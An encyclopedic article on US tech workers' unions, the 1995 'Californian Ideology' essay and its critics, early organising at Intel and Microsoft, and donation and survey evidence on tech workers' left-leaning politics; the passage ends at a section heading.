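# Tech workers' unions, their leftward politics and Silicon Valley's libertarian culture

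## The Californian ideology and why Silicon Valley had few unions

Tech workers, who are employed by software, internet, games or AI companies, have seldom belonged to unions in the United States. Since the mid-2010s, some have signed protest letters, walked out over company decisions and formed unions. In 2026 a union drive reached a frontier AI laboratory, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Surveys and donation records place tech workers well to the left of staff in most other industries. Their employers, however, developed in a region known for broadly libertarian politics, the view that individual choice and markets should settle most matters, with little role for the state or compulsory collective arrangements. People disagree about whether the past decade's organising challenges that outlook.

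### What a union does

A union is an organisation of workers that represents them in dealings with their employer. Its main tool is collective bargaining, which means negotiating one binding agreement on pay and conditions for a whole group of jobs instead of a separate deal for each person. That group, called the bargaining unit, can be a single team or a warehouse with thousands of staff. An employer has to bargain only after it has recognised the union, meaning that it has accepted the union as the unit's representative, either voluntarily or because a public body ordered it to.

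In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) runs elections that a union must win by a majority. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of Tech Labor* that American unions usually have to win these elections one company at a time, while elsewhere a single agreement can cover a whole sector. Strikes in France and Italy produced sector-wide bargaining in technology, but no American tech union of the 1960s and 1970s succeeded.

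When a majority votes for a union in an American workplace, the result also binds those who voted no, which is probably what libertarians dislike most about the system. A minority union avoids this because workers join and pay dues voluntarily. It can petition, publicise workers' concerns and support its members, but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement.

### The 1995 essay

The usual name for the valley's older outlook comes from *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster in London. They described a mix of cybernetics, free-market economics and the libertarian side of the 1960s counterculture, which they found in *Wired* magazine and in the books of writers such as Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly. *Mute*, a London art and politics magazine, printed the essay that September, and longer versions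 followed on a mailing list and in an academic journal.

Barbrook and Cameron held that many of the believers were employees. They took the term "virtual class" from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein and used it for the engineers, computer scientists, game developers and other specialists whom media and computing firms could not do without, along with some entrepreneurs. Firms could automate or subcontract much of their other work, but they could not put these specialists on an assembly line, so managers hired them on fixed-term contracts. The specialists were well paid and had a large say over where and how fast they worked, but they had no assurance of a job after the contract ended. Barbrook and Cameron compared them to the "labour aristocracy" of the nineteenth century, skilled workers whose privileges set them apart from the rest of the working class. An ideology that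 praised both markets and personal freedom suited people who lived by the market and resented being told what to do.

On 15 May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron asked how the heirs of both sides came to share a creed less than thirty years later, and their answer was technology. Some Bay Area radicals had learned from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan that electronic media would by themselves break the power of big business and big government, creating an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without censorship. Futurists such as Alvin Toffler also thought electronic media would break that power, but they expected the result to be an electronic marketplace in which every user could become an entrepreneur and the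 state would shrink. Both camps expected machines to bring about what earlier radicals had tried to win by campaigning. Both also disliked the government, the left because it paid for the military and the right because it interfered with markets. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology spread because it was vague enough for a programmer to believe in the agora and the marketplace at once.

Much of "The Californian Ideology" is about what believers in that ideology had to overlook, starting with public money. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The federal government paid most of the cost of the internet for its first twenty years, and Californian electronics firms relied on defence contracts for decades. Hobbyists who shared their work for free also contributed, notably to the personal computer. Barbrook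 and Cameron concluded that the real choice was between different kinds of mixed economy. Their favoured example was Minitel, an online network that the French state telephone company launched in 1981 by giving away the terminals.

Low-paid workers were the other omission. In the longer text on the Nettime mailing list, the poor take part in the information age only as "cheap non-unionised labour" in unhealthy chip factories. Barbrook and Cameron tied this closely to race. The ideology's hero was Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while owning nearly 200 people. They likened his estate to California, where white professionals relied on darker-skinned Californians to staff the factories, mind the children and tend the gardens. This is a reasonably accurate description of who did which job. The essay's claim that research on artificial intelligence is a search for mechanical slaves is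 much weaker, because it rests on little besides literary parallels.

### Its critics and the later histories

Silicon Valley insiders responded quickly to the essay, and Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) review their replies in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*. Louis Rossetto, the founding editor of *Wired*, called it a "Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He argued that rich early buyers pay high prices for new technology and their money eventually makes it cheap enough for everyone else, so a state that tries to spread access early will get in the way. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that faith in technology had hardly been typical of that counterculture. The game designer Celia Pearce accepted the broad diagnosis but did not recognise the portrait of a comfortable class, because the people she knew took large personal risks and taught one another what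 they had just learned.

Pearce was in the Bay Area, but Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron did no research there for their essay. They were busy setting up a master's course, which they wrote the essay partly to promote, and they worked from books, magazines and the internet. The essay therefore interprets what *Wired* and its favourite authors published, and is not evidence of how many programmers agreed with them. Barbrook also said Cameron had noticed that the designers and programmers they hoped to recruit in London voted Labour and opposed privatising the health service, yet repeated *Wired*'s free-market lines when the subject was the internet. If that was common, a tech worker's vote is a poor guide to their views on the tech industry.

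Later writers knew Silicon Valley better. Paulina Borsook, a technology journalist, brought the word "technolibertarian" into wider use with her book *Cyberselfish* (2000). She described a hostility to government that was more a reflex than a party programme, among people whose industry government had helped to build. In a 2013 study of social media start-ups, which Hepp and colleagues cite, the ethnographer Alice Marwick found similar beliefs in the next generation, including the conviction that success is a sign of intelligence and drive.

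Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) did the most to document this history, and also revised it. As Hepp and colleagues summarise the book, Turner used documents from the period to follow a network of people around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for self-education and self-reliance that Stewart Brand began publishing in 1968. The network had close ties to the Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists worked on early personal computers, to an early online community called The WELL, and later to *Wired*. Barbrook now accepts Turner's correction that the future editors of *Wired* came from the New Communalists, a wing of the counterculture that used plenty of hippie rhetoric but, Barbrook told Schneider, was never on the left. The catalogue did not mention the Vietnam War or, he added, trade unions. On this account, there was less of a conversion to explain than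 the essay suggested, because the people who mattered most had never cared much for organised politics or organised labour.

### Three claims

An outlook this loose is hard to test as a whole, but three claims within it are definite enough to compare with what tech workers have since said and done:

1. Individual contracts and job mobility serve workers better than collective bargaining.
2. Technology and markets solve social problems better than politics.
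3. Founders and owners should decide what is built.

Barbrook and Cameron never set the claims out like this, and a person could easily hold one and reject the others. The claim about technology and markets is the closest to their text. They wrote that the ideology's prophets thought political debate was "a waste of breath", because markets and networks would determine the future anyway.

"The Californian Ideology" supports the claim about founders less directly. Barbrook and Cameron described a cult of the entrepreneur, in which founders were the only people "cool and courageous enough to take risks" and everyone else should leave them alone. But in 1995 "everyone else" meant regulators. Nobody was yet worried about a company's own engineers refusing to build something. Barbrook and Cameron come closest to that question when they complain that entrepreneurs gave little credit to the people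 who worked for them.

On contracts and mobility, the essay says only that each member of the virtual class could hope to become a successful entrepreneur. Someone who expects to become an entrepreneur has little use for a union. Sum and colleagues, who interviewed 44 American tech workers and union staff involved in organising, explicitly argue that the ideology discourages unions by teaching workers to think of themselves as self-reliant innovators. However, their interviewees had all rejected that lesson, so the study is better evidence of the obstacles organisers faced than of how many of their colleagues saw themselves this way.

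### Why skilled staff did not organise

Barbrook, a Marxist, told Schneider that ideology follows from economic conditions and does not create them, so he would not explain the lack of unions by the Californian ideology. Conditions in Silicon Valley gave skilled staff fairly good reasons to stay out of unions, whether or not they accepted the libertarian ideas in *Wired*.

One reason Silicon Valley had few unions was employee ownership. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded the chip maker Intel in 1968, gave stock options to all of Intel's engineers and most of its office staff. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it pays off if the share price rises. Noyce preferred options to profit-sharing because he thought people who shared profits would concentrate on products that already sold, while people with options would pursue research breakthroughs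 that raised the share price. Discouraging unions was a by-product. An engineer with options gains when the company grows and stands to lose when a strike hurts it, which blurs the line between staff and owners.

High pay and easy job changes also discouraged unions. In a Cornell University field study, *A Discussion of Organizing and Legal Strategies in a High Technology Environment*, Van Jaarsveld and Adler (1999) noted that the 1997 median wage in every high-tech industry was above the median for all industries. Even the contract staff they interviewed at Microsoft, whom temp agencies employed on worse terms than regular employees, knew that their skills were in demand and had a "stunning sense of economic independence and labor market invincibility". Workers who expect to find a better job within weeks will tend to leave a bad one rather than spend a year organising a union.

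The same study gives reason to doubt this invincibility. The agencies made contractors sign non-compete clauses and penalised anyone who switched to another agency, and some contractors turned down better-paid work elsewhere in Microsoft to avoid the penalty. Microsoft accepted certain kinds of worker only from certain agencies, so a software tester who was also a good editor could not simply move to an editing job. In at least one group, Microsoft let managers offer a contractor from another team a raise of no more than five per cent. Van Jaarsveld and Adler thought these contractors were less mobile than other temporary workers, partly because many stayed on in the hope of a permanent job. On the first of the three claims, then, private employers limited mobility even during the boom.

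Companies also worked to keep unions out. Truthout's *Up Against the Open Shop* quotes Noyce as saying "remaining non-union is an essential for survival for most of our companies". He argued that union work rules would put them out of business, and that the country had to avoid deep divisions between workers and management. At Intel he did away with executive suites and reserved parking, sat in the same open room as the clerks and let anyone call a meeting. Several unions tried to organise the company in its early years, but only one attempt came to a vote, and the union lost by about four to one. One cannot tell from the result alone how much of that margin came from agreement with Noyce and how much from his known hostility to unions.

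By the 1990s managers were treating the question of unions as closed. New Labor Forum's *Land of the Open Shop* describes, from the unions' side, a hearing in San Jose on labour law reform. A spokesman for a business coalition said there that unions in their existing form were "no longer relevant". When members of the federal commission asked whether the industry's staff committees could ever bargain over pay, a trade association's representative replied that the very concept of representation "seems archaic". The audience laughed when an executive of the network equipment maker 3Com, asked what a worker who disagreed with a management decision should do, answered that her company had an open-door policy.

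### The factories and the cleaners

None of this explains why manual workers had few unions. They had neither stock options nor high pay, and they did try to organise. From the early 1970s, workers at National Semiconductor, Fairchild and other chip plants formed committees affiliated with the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, a small left-wing union. According to New Labor Forum, the committees had a core of more than 500 members by the early 1980s, though the national union had just one organiser in the valley, who ran the mimeograph machine from his garage. The committees won some cost-of-living raises with leaflets and stickers, and former members later campaigned successfully against a cancer-causing solvent, but the committees never came close to winning union recognition. Companies fired activists and moved production to places with lower wages, and employment in the valley's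 plants fell from 102,200 in 1983 to 73,700 ten years later. The committees dispersed as their members looked for work elsewhere.

The manual work that stayed went increasingly to contractors, which made organising harder because a big customer can move its orders to another supplier if a contractor's workers form a union. Versatronex, a circuit-board assembler in Sunnyvale, paid new starters the minimum wage of $4.25 an hour. Its workers struck for six weeks in 1992 after the company fired a man who had spoken up at a meeting, and then petitioned for a union election. Versatronex closed the plant the following January.

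Janitors had more success than production workers. In 1990 more than 130 cleaners at Apple's headquarters, employed by the contractor Shine Maintenance, joined a service workers' union. Shine demanded proof of legal residence and dismissed almost all of them. A year of pickets, a hunger strike and a boycott of Apple products followed, and in 1992 Apple's janitors got a union contract. Hewlett-Packard's janitors were next, and over 1,500 new members joined as other cleaning firms sought agreements. New Labor Forum explains the difference by saying that companies tolerated unions among cleaners and builders but not among production workers, whether their own or a contractor's. A simpler factor is that companies can move circuit board assembly to another country, but not the cleaning of their local offices.

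### WashTech

The best-documented early attempt to unionise software workers took place at Microsoft, near Seattle. In 1999 about 35 per cent of the company's high-tech workforce in Washington State were contractors on the payrolls of temp agencies. They wore orange badges, while employees wore blue ones, and they needed special permission to use the company's playing fields. A union survey found that 37 per cent of them had been there for more than two years, hence the nickname "permatemps".

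The Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, or WashTech, grew out of opposition to a state regulation. In October 1997 Washington's labour department proposed to end the right to overtime pay for computer professionals who earned more than $27.63 an hour. It received about 750 protests, mostly by email, but went ahead anyway. Van Jaarsveld and Adler recount that the county's labour council obtained the messages through a public records request and invited the people who had written the best ones to a meeting. The group became WashTech in March 1998 and soon joined the Communications Workers of America, a large telecoms union.

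The union stayed small. The Christian Science Monitor's *The seeds of a high-tech union sprout in Washington* counted 185 members after eighteen months, when Microsoft alone had 6,000 temps. In spring 1999 one team of contractors declared itself a bargaining unit and asked for negotiations. The team had 16 members according to the Los Angeles Times' *16 Microsoft Temps Organize Into Bargaining Unit* (1999), and 18 according to van Jaarsveld and Adler. Microsoft and the agencies refused to recognise them, and the team had known from the start that the law did not oblige either to negotiate. The NLRB's joint-employer rule made it nearly impossible to organise a workplace where the staff of two employers worked side by side, which was how Microsoft had arranged its workforce. The team's project mattered to Microsoft, however, and the company narrowed the pay gaps within the group and moved some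 members to a higher job grade.

The official procedure did not guarantee a union either. When DecisionOne, a computer support firm in Seattle, announced layoffs, 18 employees asked WashTech to help them form a unit. The company challenged the unit before the NLRB and lost. It then improved its severance offer and encouraged the workers to drop the union, which they did.

The biggest sum came from a lawsuit in which temporary workers at Microsoft sought the benefits and stock options that its regular employees received. The company eventually paid $97 million to more than 8,000 of them, according to an account carried by Portside. Van Jaarsveld and Adler, writing before the settlement, credited Microsoft with pressing the agencies to improve benefits and starting to convert some long-term temporary posts into permanent jobs, but could not say whether the lawsuit or the union had prompted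 these changes. WashTech never won the right to bargain at Microsoft. In These Times' *Tech Workers Combat Offshoring* reports that the union helped Amazon staff get better severance when their jobs moved to another state, and then campaigned against sending programming work abroad.

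## What surveys and donation records show about tech workers' politics

Few software workers joined WashTech, but people stay out of unions for many reasons, and many who do still vote for left-wing parties. Researchers have therefore used campaign donations, opinion surveys and election returns to study tech workers' politics.

Accounts of the results often fail to distinguish whether tech workers are to the left of other people from whether they have moved left in the past ten or twenty years. A workforce that gave nine-tenths of its donations to Democrats in both 2004 and 2024 would be on the left without having moved. The evidence on where tech workers stand relative to other people is fairly strong for the United States, but the evidence on whether they have moved is patchier, and the longest detailed study stops in 2014, before most of the recent organising began.

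### How donations become evidence

US election agencies require political donors to give their name, address, occupation and employer, so anyone can add up what a company's staff gave to each party. Quartz's *Your job is a good indicator of your politics* explains how Adam Bonica, a Stanford political scientist, used more than 100 million state and federal donations to score people from liberal (in the American sense, left of centre) to conservative, according to the candidates they had supported. Bonica updated the figures for Quartz with donations from 2014 to 2018. Tech workers were among the left-leaning groups, along with publishers, university staff and people in creative jobs. Oil, gas, coal, mining and farming leaned right.

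Because a donation costs money, it is probably a more sincere expression of someone's politics than a survey answer. But most people never donate, and federal campaigns have to name only donors whose gifts total more than $200. Bonica counted only people who had given $200 to at least two candidates.

Donors also differ somewhat from their colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026) quotes a study by Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan, who measured political segregation between workplaces. The average Democrat's co-workers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's. The gap was 14.8 points among donors and 11.6 among everyone else. Donation records therefore probably make a left-leaning company look more lopsided than it is, though a difference of about three points is too small to make a conservative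 workforce look liberal.

### Where American tech workers stand

Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm compared American tech workers with employees in all other sectors. Their study, published in *The Sociological Review*, is the most direct comparison between industries. In the institute's interview *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling said that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than tech workers, and that no sector had employees with stronger anti-establishment views.

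Selling associated left-liberal values with social equality, economic redistribution and environmentalism. He used "anti-establishment" to mean a distaste for established authority, which could include rejecting mainstream media or criticising the two-party system. Tech's leaders were generally less conservative than leaders in other sectors, but tech employees were so far to the left that the gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of the eighteen sectors.

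The institute's press release, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, describes tech as the industry whose employees sympathise most with left-wing values, which is hard to reconcile with tech's second place in the results, behind arts and entertainment. It also gives ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example of staff politics shaping a product, but a comparison of employees' views across industries cannot establish that.

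Selling attributed the pattern to the profession rather than the firms. If he is right, a programmer at a bank should have much the same politics as a programmer at Google. He did not know how tech workers come to hold these views, but he suggested early exposure to online culture, university education and high intelligence, all of which he said are associated with liberal and anti-establishment values in general.

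The support for redistribution in this profile conflicts with the Californian ideology, but the distrust of authority is compatible with it, since Barbrook and Cameron found plenty of that distrust among both the hippies and the free-marketeers. A worker who despises both parties and the newspapers might be a socialist or a libertarian.

Election returns also show Silicon Valley leaning left. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reported that Santa Clara County, which covers most of the valley, voted for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 68 per cent to 28 in 2024, even after an eight-point swing towards Trump, the same as in California as a whole. Many of the county's voters do not work in tech, so the result is only weak evidence about those who do. However, the executive director of the county's Republican Party told Riccardi that the party had gained some new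 members but few from the tech industry.

### Tech workers outside the United States

European evidence comes mostly from the European Social Survey, which questions a cross-section of residents in each participating country roughly every two years. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) applies the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values to the surveys from 2012 to 2020. The survey describes imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich, and asks respondents how much they resemble each one. Schwartz's theory arranges the answers into opposing values, such as openness to change versus attachment to security and tradition, and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) versus the pursuit of wealth and power.

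European tech workers valued openness to change, individualism and universalism, and gave little weight to conservative values. Software developers differed substantively from people in other occupations, but tech workers who did not write software held much the same values as other professionals and managers. A study that samples only engineers therefore tends to exaggerate how unusual the industry is.

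These values do not settle what someone thinks about taxes or unions, since a person who prizes independence and cares about strangers could favour a large welfare state or hardly any state. *Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) came closer to measuring policy views by adding data from the International Social Survey Programme, which puts the same questions to people in dozens of countries. It examined cultural views, economic views and trust in the establishment separately. Tech workers outside the United States tended to share American tech workers' cultural liberalism, but not their left-wing economic views or distrust of the establishment. Developers again held more extreme preferences than their non-developer colleagues or other professional elites.

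This result counts against the view that tech work itself produces opponents of the free market. Cultural liberalism without left-wing economics is fairly close to what Barbrook and Cameron described in 1995. If that combination is common among tech workers elsewhere, American tech workers' economic views probably have causes specific to the United States. For example, programmers in countries with public health insurance and cheap universities may have less to gain from a move to the left. Be'ery and colleagues also point to the industry's demographics. Young graduates in big cities are often culturally liberal whatever their job, so tech workers' politics may partly reflect who the industry hires.

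### Employee donations by party, 2000 to 2026

Tech was a minor source of campaign money until the end of the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology Firms Getting Into the Spirit of (Political) Giving* reports that computer and internet firms gave $31.6 million in the two-year 2000 election cycle, up from less than $9 million four years earlier. The sector rose from 33rd to eighth among industries over that period.

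By 2004 the sector leaned Democratic, although this depended on which companies counted as technology. InternetNews' *Tech Backed Kerry in 2004* reported that tech favoured John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, while telephone utilities gave $517,000 of their $724,000 to George W. Bush. Sellers of telecoms services and equipment divided their donations almost evenly.

The longest series of donation records for a single company covers Google and its parent, Alphabet. The political data firm GovPredict compiled it, and *Study* (2018), published by the conservative outlet TheBlaze, described the method. Employees had written their employer's name in 233 ways and given to 1,105 committees. Most of the committees had a party label from the Federal Election Commission, and GovPredict assigned the rest by hand, counting an environmental group's fund as Democratic, for example. On this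 basis, more than 90 per cent of the money since 2004 went to Democrats. The Republican share was highest in 2010, at 19 per cent, and lowest in 2016, when Alphabet's staff gave $5.8 million to Democrats and $403,000 to Republicans.

Figures were similar across the industry during Trump's first candidacy. BuzzFeed News' *Clinton Receives Thirty Times As Much Tech Cash As Trump* examined twenty companies, including Twitter, Facebook, Dell and Intel, and found that their workers had given $4.4 million to Hillary Clinton and $146,000 to Trump.

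Giving moved slightly towards the Republicans over the next few elections. The Information analysed donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta and found that the Republican share was 8 per cent in 2018, 5 per cent in 2020 and, shortly before the vote, 15 per cent in the 2022 cycle. That is still below the 19 per cent that Google's staff alone had given in 2010, so the article's headline, which described a growing embrace of conservatives, may be too strong. A Democratic president faced midterm elections in both 2010 and 2022, whereas Trump was president in 2018. The rise could therefore owe as much to who was in the White House as to any change of outlook, though two elections are not enough to establish a pattern.

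A second set of figures for 2020 is quite different. The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) put the Democratic share of donations at 77 per cent for employees of Facebook and of Amazon, 84 per cent at Apple and 88 per cent at Google. If Republicans received only 5 per cent, a good deal of money went to neither party. Some of it probably went to the companies' own political action committees, or PACs, which collect donations and pass them on to candidates. The Markup found that the PACs of Google, Amazon and Facebook divided their money almost equally between the parties. An analyst at the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks campaign money, said that business PACs give mainly to gain access to important members of Congress. An engineer's donation to one is therefore weak evidence of the engineer's own politics.

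In 2024, several of the industry's best-known figures backed Trump, but most employee donations went to Harris. Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris* reported that Microsoft's employees and their families had given Harris $1.1 million and Trump $88,000. At Amazon the amounts were $1 million and $116,000. Alphabet's employees gave Harris over $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump, according to the Starkville Daily News. Meta's employees gave Harris $835,000 and Trump $25,000, according to ThePrint. *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024) found that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX also gave overwhelmingly to Democrats, although Musk, who runs all three companies, spent more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans.

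Donations in races against Trump make the industry look more Democratic than its total giving does. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Democrats received about 80 per cent of all donations from the communications and electronics sector in the 2024 cycle, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft. Staff who would not give to Trump may still have given to a Republican senator or a company PAC.

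Quiver Quantitative's *Election Contributions* gives a party split for Alphabet staff's 2026 donations, but the split is based on only about $44,000. The table's percentages for presidential candidates come from dividing the dollar amounts above.

| Cycle | Whose donations | What counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google | All parties and causes | 19% Republican | TheBlaze |
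| 2016 | Alphabet | All parties and causes | 94% Democratic | TheBlaze |
| 2016, to September | Twenty tech companies | Clinton and Trump | 97% to Clinton | BuzzFeed News |
| 2018 | Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta | Candidates and PACs | 8% Republican | The Information |
| 2020 | Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta | Candidates and PACs | 5% Republican | The Information |
| 2020 | Google | All employee donations | 88% Democratic | The Markup |
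| 2022, to October | Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta | Candidates and PACs | 15% Republican | The Information |
| 2024, part | Microsoft, with families | Harris and Trump | 93% to Harris | Fox Business |
| 2024, part | Amazon, with families | Harris and Trump | 90% to Harris | Fox Business |
| 2024 | Communications and electronics | All donations | About 80% Democratic | Political Wire |
| 2026, early | Alphabet | Donations with a party label | 84% Democratic | Quiver Quantitative |

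The rows cover different companies and count different things, so they should not be read as a single trend. The safest comparisons are within a single source. In GovPredict's series, Google's staff gave heavily to Democrats from the start, and in The Information's, Republicans gained a little between 2018 and 2022. Neither series shows a steady move to the left. A rising Democratic share of tech workers' donations is unlikely to have been the main reason they started organising in the mid-2010s, since the share was already so high that it had little room to rise.

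### Counting dollars and counting donors

All the figures in the table are shares of money, so a single rich donor can change them even if everyone else gives as before. In an invented example, a company has 100 donors. In the first election each gives $250, and 80 of them give to Democrats. In the second election everyone supports the same party as before, but one of the 20 Republicans, now a wealthy executive, gives $50,000.

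| Invented example | To Democrats | To Republicans | Democratic share of donors | Democratic share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Second election | $20,000 | $54,750 | 80% | 27% |

The company would appear to have swung to the right if donations were measured only in dollars, but counting donors would show no change.

Real donations are just as uneven. The Markup noted that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave more than $20 million to one Democratic PAC in 2020, roughly four times what Google's staff gave. Tech industry totals that include people like him largely reflect the politics of a few billionaires. The OpenSecrets database, which most news stories draw on, also counts donations from company owners and from the immediate families of owners and workers.

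A single entry can also skew a small total. In Quiver Quantitative's 2026 figures, Alphabet's staff gave Republicans $7,022, of which $7,000 went to one congressman, Jason Smith. Without that entry, the Democratic share would be almost 100 per cent instead of 84. Missing party labels can affect the share too. The same list has no label for $7,000 given to a fund for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, or for $4,860 given through ActBlue, which processes donations to Democrats.

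The share of donated dollars that goes to Democrats may understate how many tech workers favour them. Quartz found that in 2014 just over half of the left-leaning occupations had median donations below $100, while none of the conservative ones did. If people on the left typically give less, they will make up a larger share of a company's donors than of the dollars donated.

### Inventors, 1980 to 2014

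The best evidence of long-term change concerns people who hold patents. *Political contributions by American inventors* (Short, 2024) matches US residents named on patents since 1979 with donation records by name, place and employer. Short kept only matches that the software rated at least 99 per cent likely to be correct. This left 30,603 inventors who had donated in federal elections between 1980 and 2014.

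Many inventors with patents work outside the tech industry, on things like drugs, crops and shoe designs. Short deliberately included them all, arguing that studies of a few internet companies give a false impression of the people who produce new technology. Inventors in computing gave heavily to Democrats, but those in agriculture and resource extraction gave heavily to Republicans.

In 1980, 68.5 per cent of inventors who donated gave to Republicans, but by 2014, 62.9 per cent gave to Democrats. Republicans still received most of the money in 2014, with 58.5 per cent, down from 73.3 per cent in 1980.

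Short looked at inventors who gave to only one party in each election and checked whether they switched parties from one election to the next. Between 1982 and 2004, a larger share usually switched from Republicans to Democrats than in the other direction, with 1996 as the exception. From about 2006, the shares switching in each direction were small and roughly equal.

Newcomers also moved the average Democratic donor among inventors to the left. On the scale Short used, lower scores are more liberal, and each donor has one fixed score for all elections. The average for inventors who gave to Democrats was about −0.08 until 1990 and had dropped to −1.23 by 2012. Because individual scores were fixed, the entire drop came from a change in who gave, as inventors who were more liberal began to donate and the moderates of the 1980s became a smaller share of the group.

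Short then asked whether this had anything to do with being an inventor. He paired inventors with non-inventor donors who shared their gender, employer and congressional district. In 2012 the inventors were only 0.13 points more liberal than their counterparts. Short calculated that differences between inventors and non-inventors explain about 11 per cent of the total change of 1.15 points. From 2008 the inventors were slightly less likely than their counterparts to give to Democrats. More of them were giving to PACs with no clear party, mostly their employers' own, and they had not turned to the Republicans.

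Most of the change appears to follow geography. Short compared all the Democratic donors at companies with patents, whether or not they were inventors, in 1992 and 2012. The differences in average ideology between companies hardly changed, while the variation between districts fell by about 84 per cent, to almost nothing. Democratic donors at these companies had come to live in uniformly liberal places. In 2012, roughly 60 per cent of inventors' donations to each party came from just 148 zip codes.

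The comparison does not show that geography explains the other 89 per cent, because Short's pairs shared an employer and a gender as well as a district. More importantly for tech, a Google lawyer or salesperson who has never filed a patent still works in the industry, so finding that inventors resemble such colleagues does not show whether Google's staff as a whole differ politically from the staff of a nearby hospital. The effects of place and industry also overlap, since a district may have become more liberal partly because tech companies filled it with graduates. The study does undermine the idea that inventing things for a living pushes people to the left.

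### New staff and old staff

Short's newcomers illustrate a general difficulty, which is that a workforce's politics can shift through hiring even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of a company's 1,000 employees are Democrats. If the company hires another 1,000 people, of whom 80 per cent are Democrats, the overall share rises to 70 per cent. Tech companies have grown fast enough to make hiring on this scale realistic.

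Turnover has had a similar effect at the top of American business. Steel (2025), in *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, studied 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 companies in all industries. Their average position moved from modestly conservative to roughly centrist, largely because different people held the jobs. However, ProMarket reports that their total spending remained skewed to the right. A Semafor article by Jones wrongly cited Steel's study of these leaders as evidence about corporate employees.

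Tech companies also hire mostly college graduates, and Axios' *Corporate America's leftward shift* (2024) notes that white Americans with college degrees increasingly identify as Democrats, while those without degrees are moving right. The industry would therefore have become more Democratic even if its recruits were no different from other graduates.

Workplaces can also change people's politics. In *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, Chinoy and Koenen (2024) joined voter files to online résumés for 34.5 million people. They found that a Democrat's or Republican's co-worker was 10 per cent more likely to share their party than the local balance of the parties would predict. To test whether workplaces influence people's politics or people choose like-minded workplaces, they looked at when party affiliation changed relative to job moves. Among workers with no prior commitment to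 a party, affiliation began to shift after they joined a new employer, so Chinoy and Koenen conclude that these workers adopt the politics of their workplace. A politically undecided graduate who joins Google may well become a Democrat there.

Neither process seems to have increased political separation between American workplaces much in recent years. In the study by Frake, Hurst and Kagan that Marginal Revolution quotes, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' co-workers was 11.1 points in 2012 and 11.0 in 2024. The gap shrank to 2.9 points when they compared people in the same area, industry and occupation, which suggests that where people live and the work they do account for most of the separation. These are national averages, so tech could have moved while other industries moved the opposite way.

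### Democratic voters and left-wing economics

Donation records don't show why people gave to Democrats. Immigration is one obvious reason, since the industry recruits around the world. Riccardi describes how Google employees, joined by a co-founder and the chief executive, protested against Trump's immigration restrictions early in his first term. People could join that protest and still support free markets. Technology founders surveyed in 2017 supported redistribution but held conservative views on regulation, a split much like that of Barbrook's Labour-voting London programmers.

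Primary donations are more informative, because the donor is choosing among Democrats. *Tech Workers for Bernie*, in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, cites an early 2020 *Financial Times* analysis of donations by Californian tech workers at eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple. They were considerably more likely to support Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist, than any other candidate for the nomination, including Elizabeth Warren, another critic of the largest tech companies. Sanders wanted to rein in those companies and proposed public health insurance for everyone, funded partly by taxes on high incomes. Median pay at Google in 2018 was $246,884, so a fair number of his supporters there would have expected higher tax bills.

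Jacobin's explanation is that tech workers, like other workers, care about health insurance and student debt. The Institute for Futures Studies also found disproportionate support for Sanders among tech workers, which is the clearest sign in the donation records that their politics extend beyond cultural liberalism. But this is evidence from only one year. Showing that they had moved left on economics would require the same comparison for Sanders's 2016 campaign, or a survey that asked tech workers the same economic questions before and after the organising began.

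Donations to single-issue campaigns can show more specific political views. Mission Local reports that staff at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate who had written a bill to regulate AI laboratories. Their donations show support for a state role in deciding how companies build technology, which the Californian ideology rejects. They do not necessarily show support for unions, since a donor could favour strict safety rules but prefer to negotiate their own salary.

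## How founders and executives differ politically from their staff

Technology founders, like their staff, mostly vote for Democrats, but they disagree with most other Democrats about regulation and unions. The best evidence comes from *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, for which the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives in February 2017.

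### The 2017 survey

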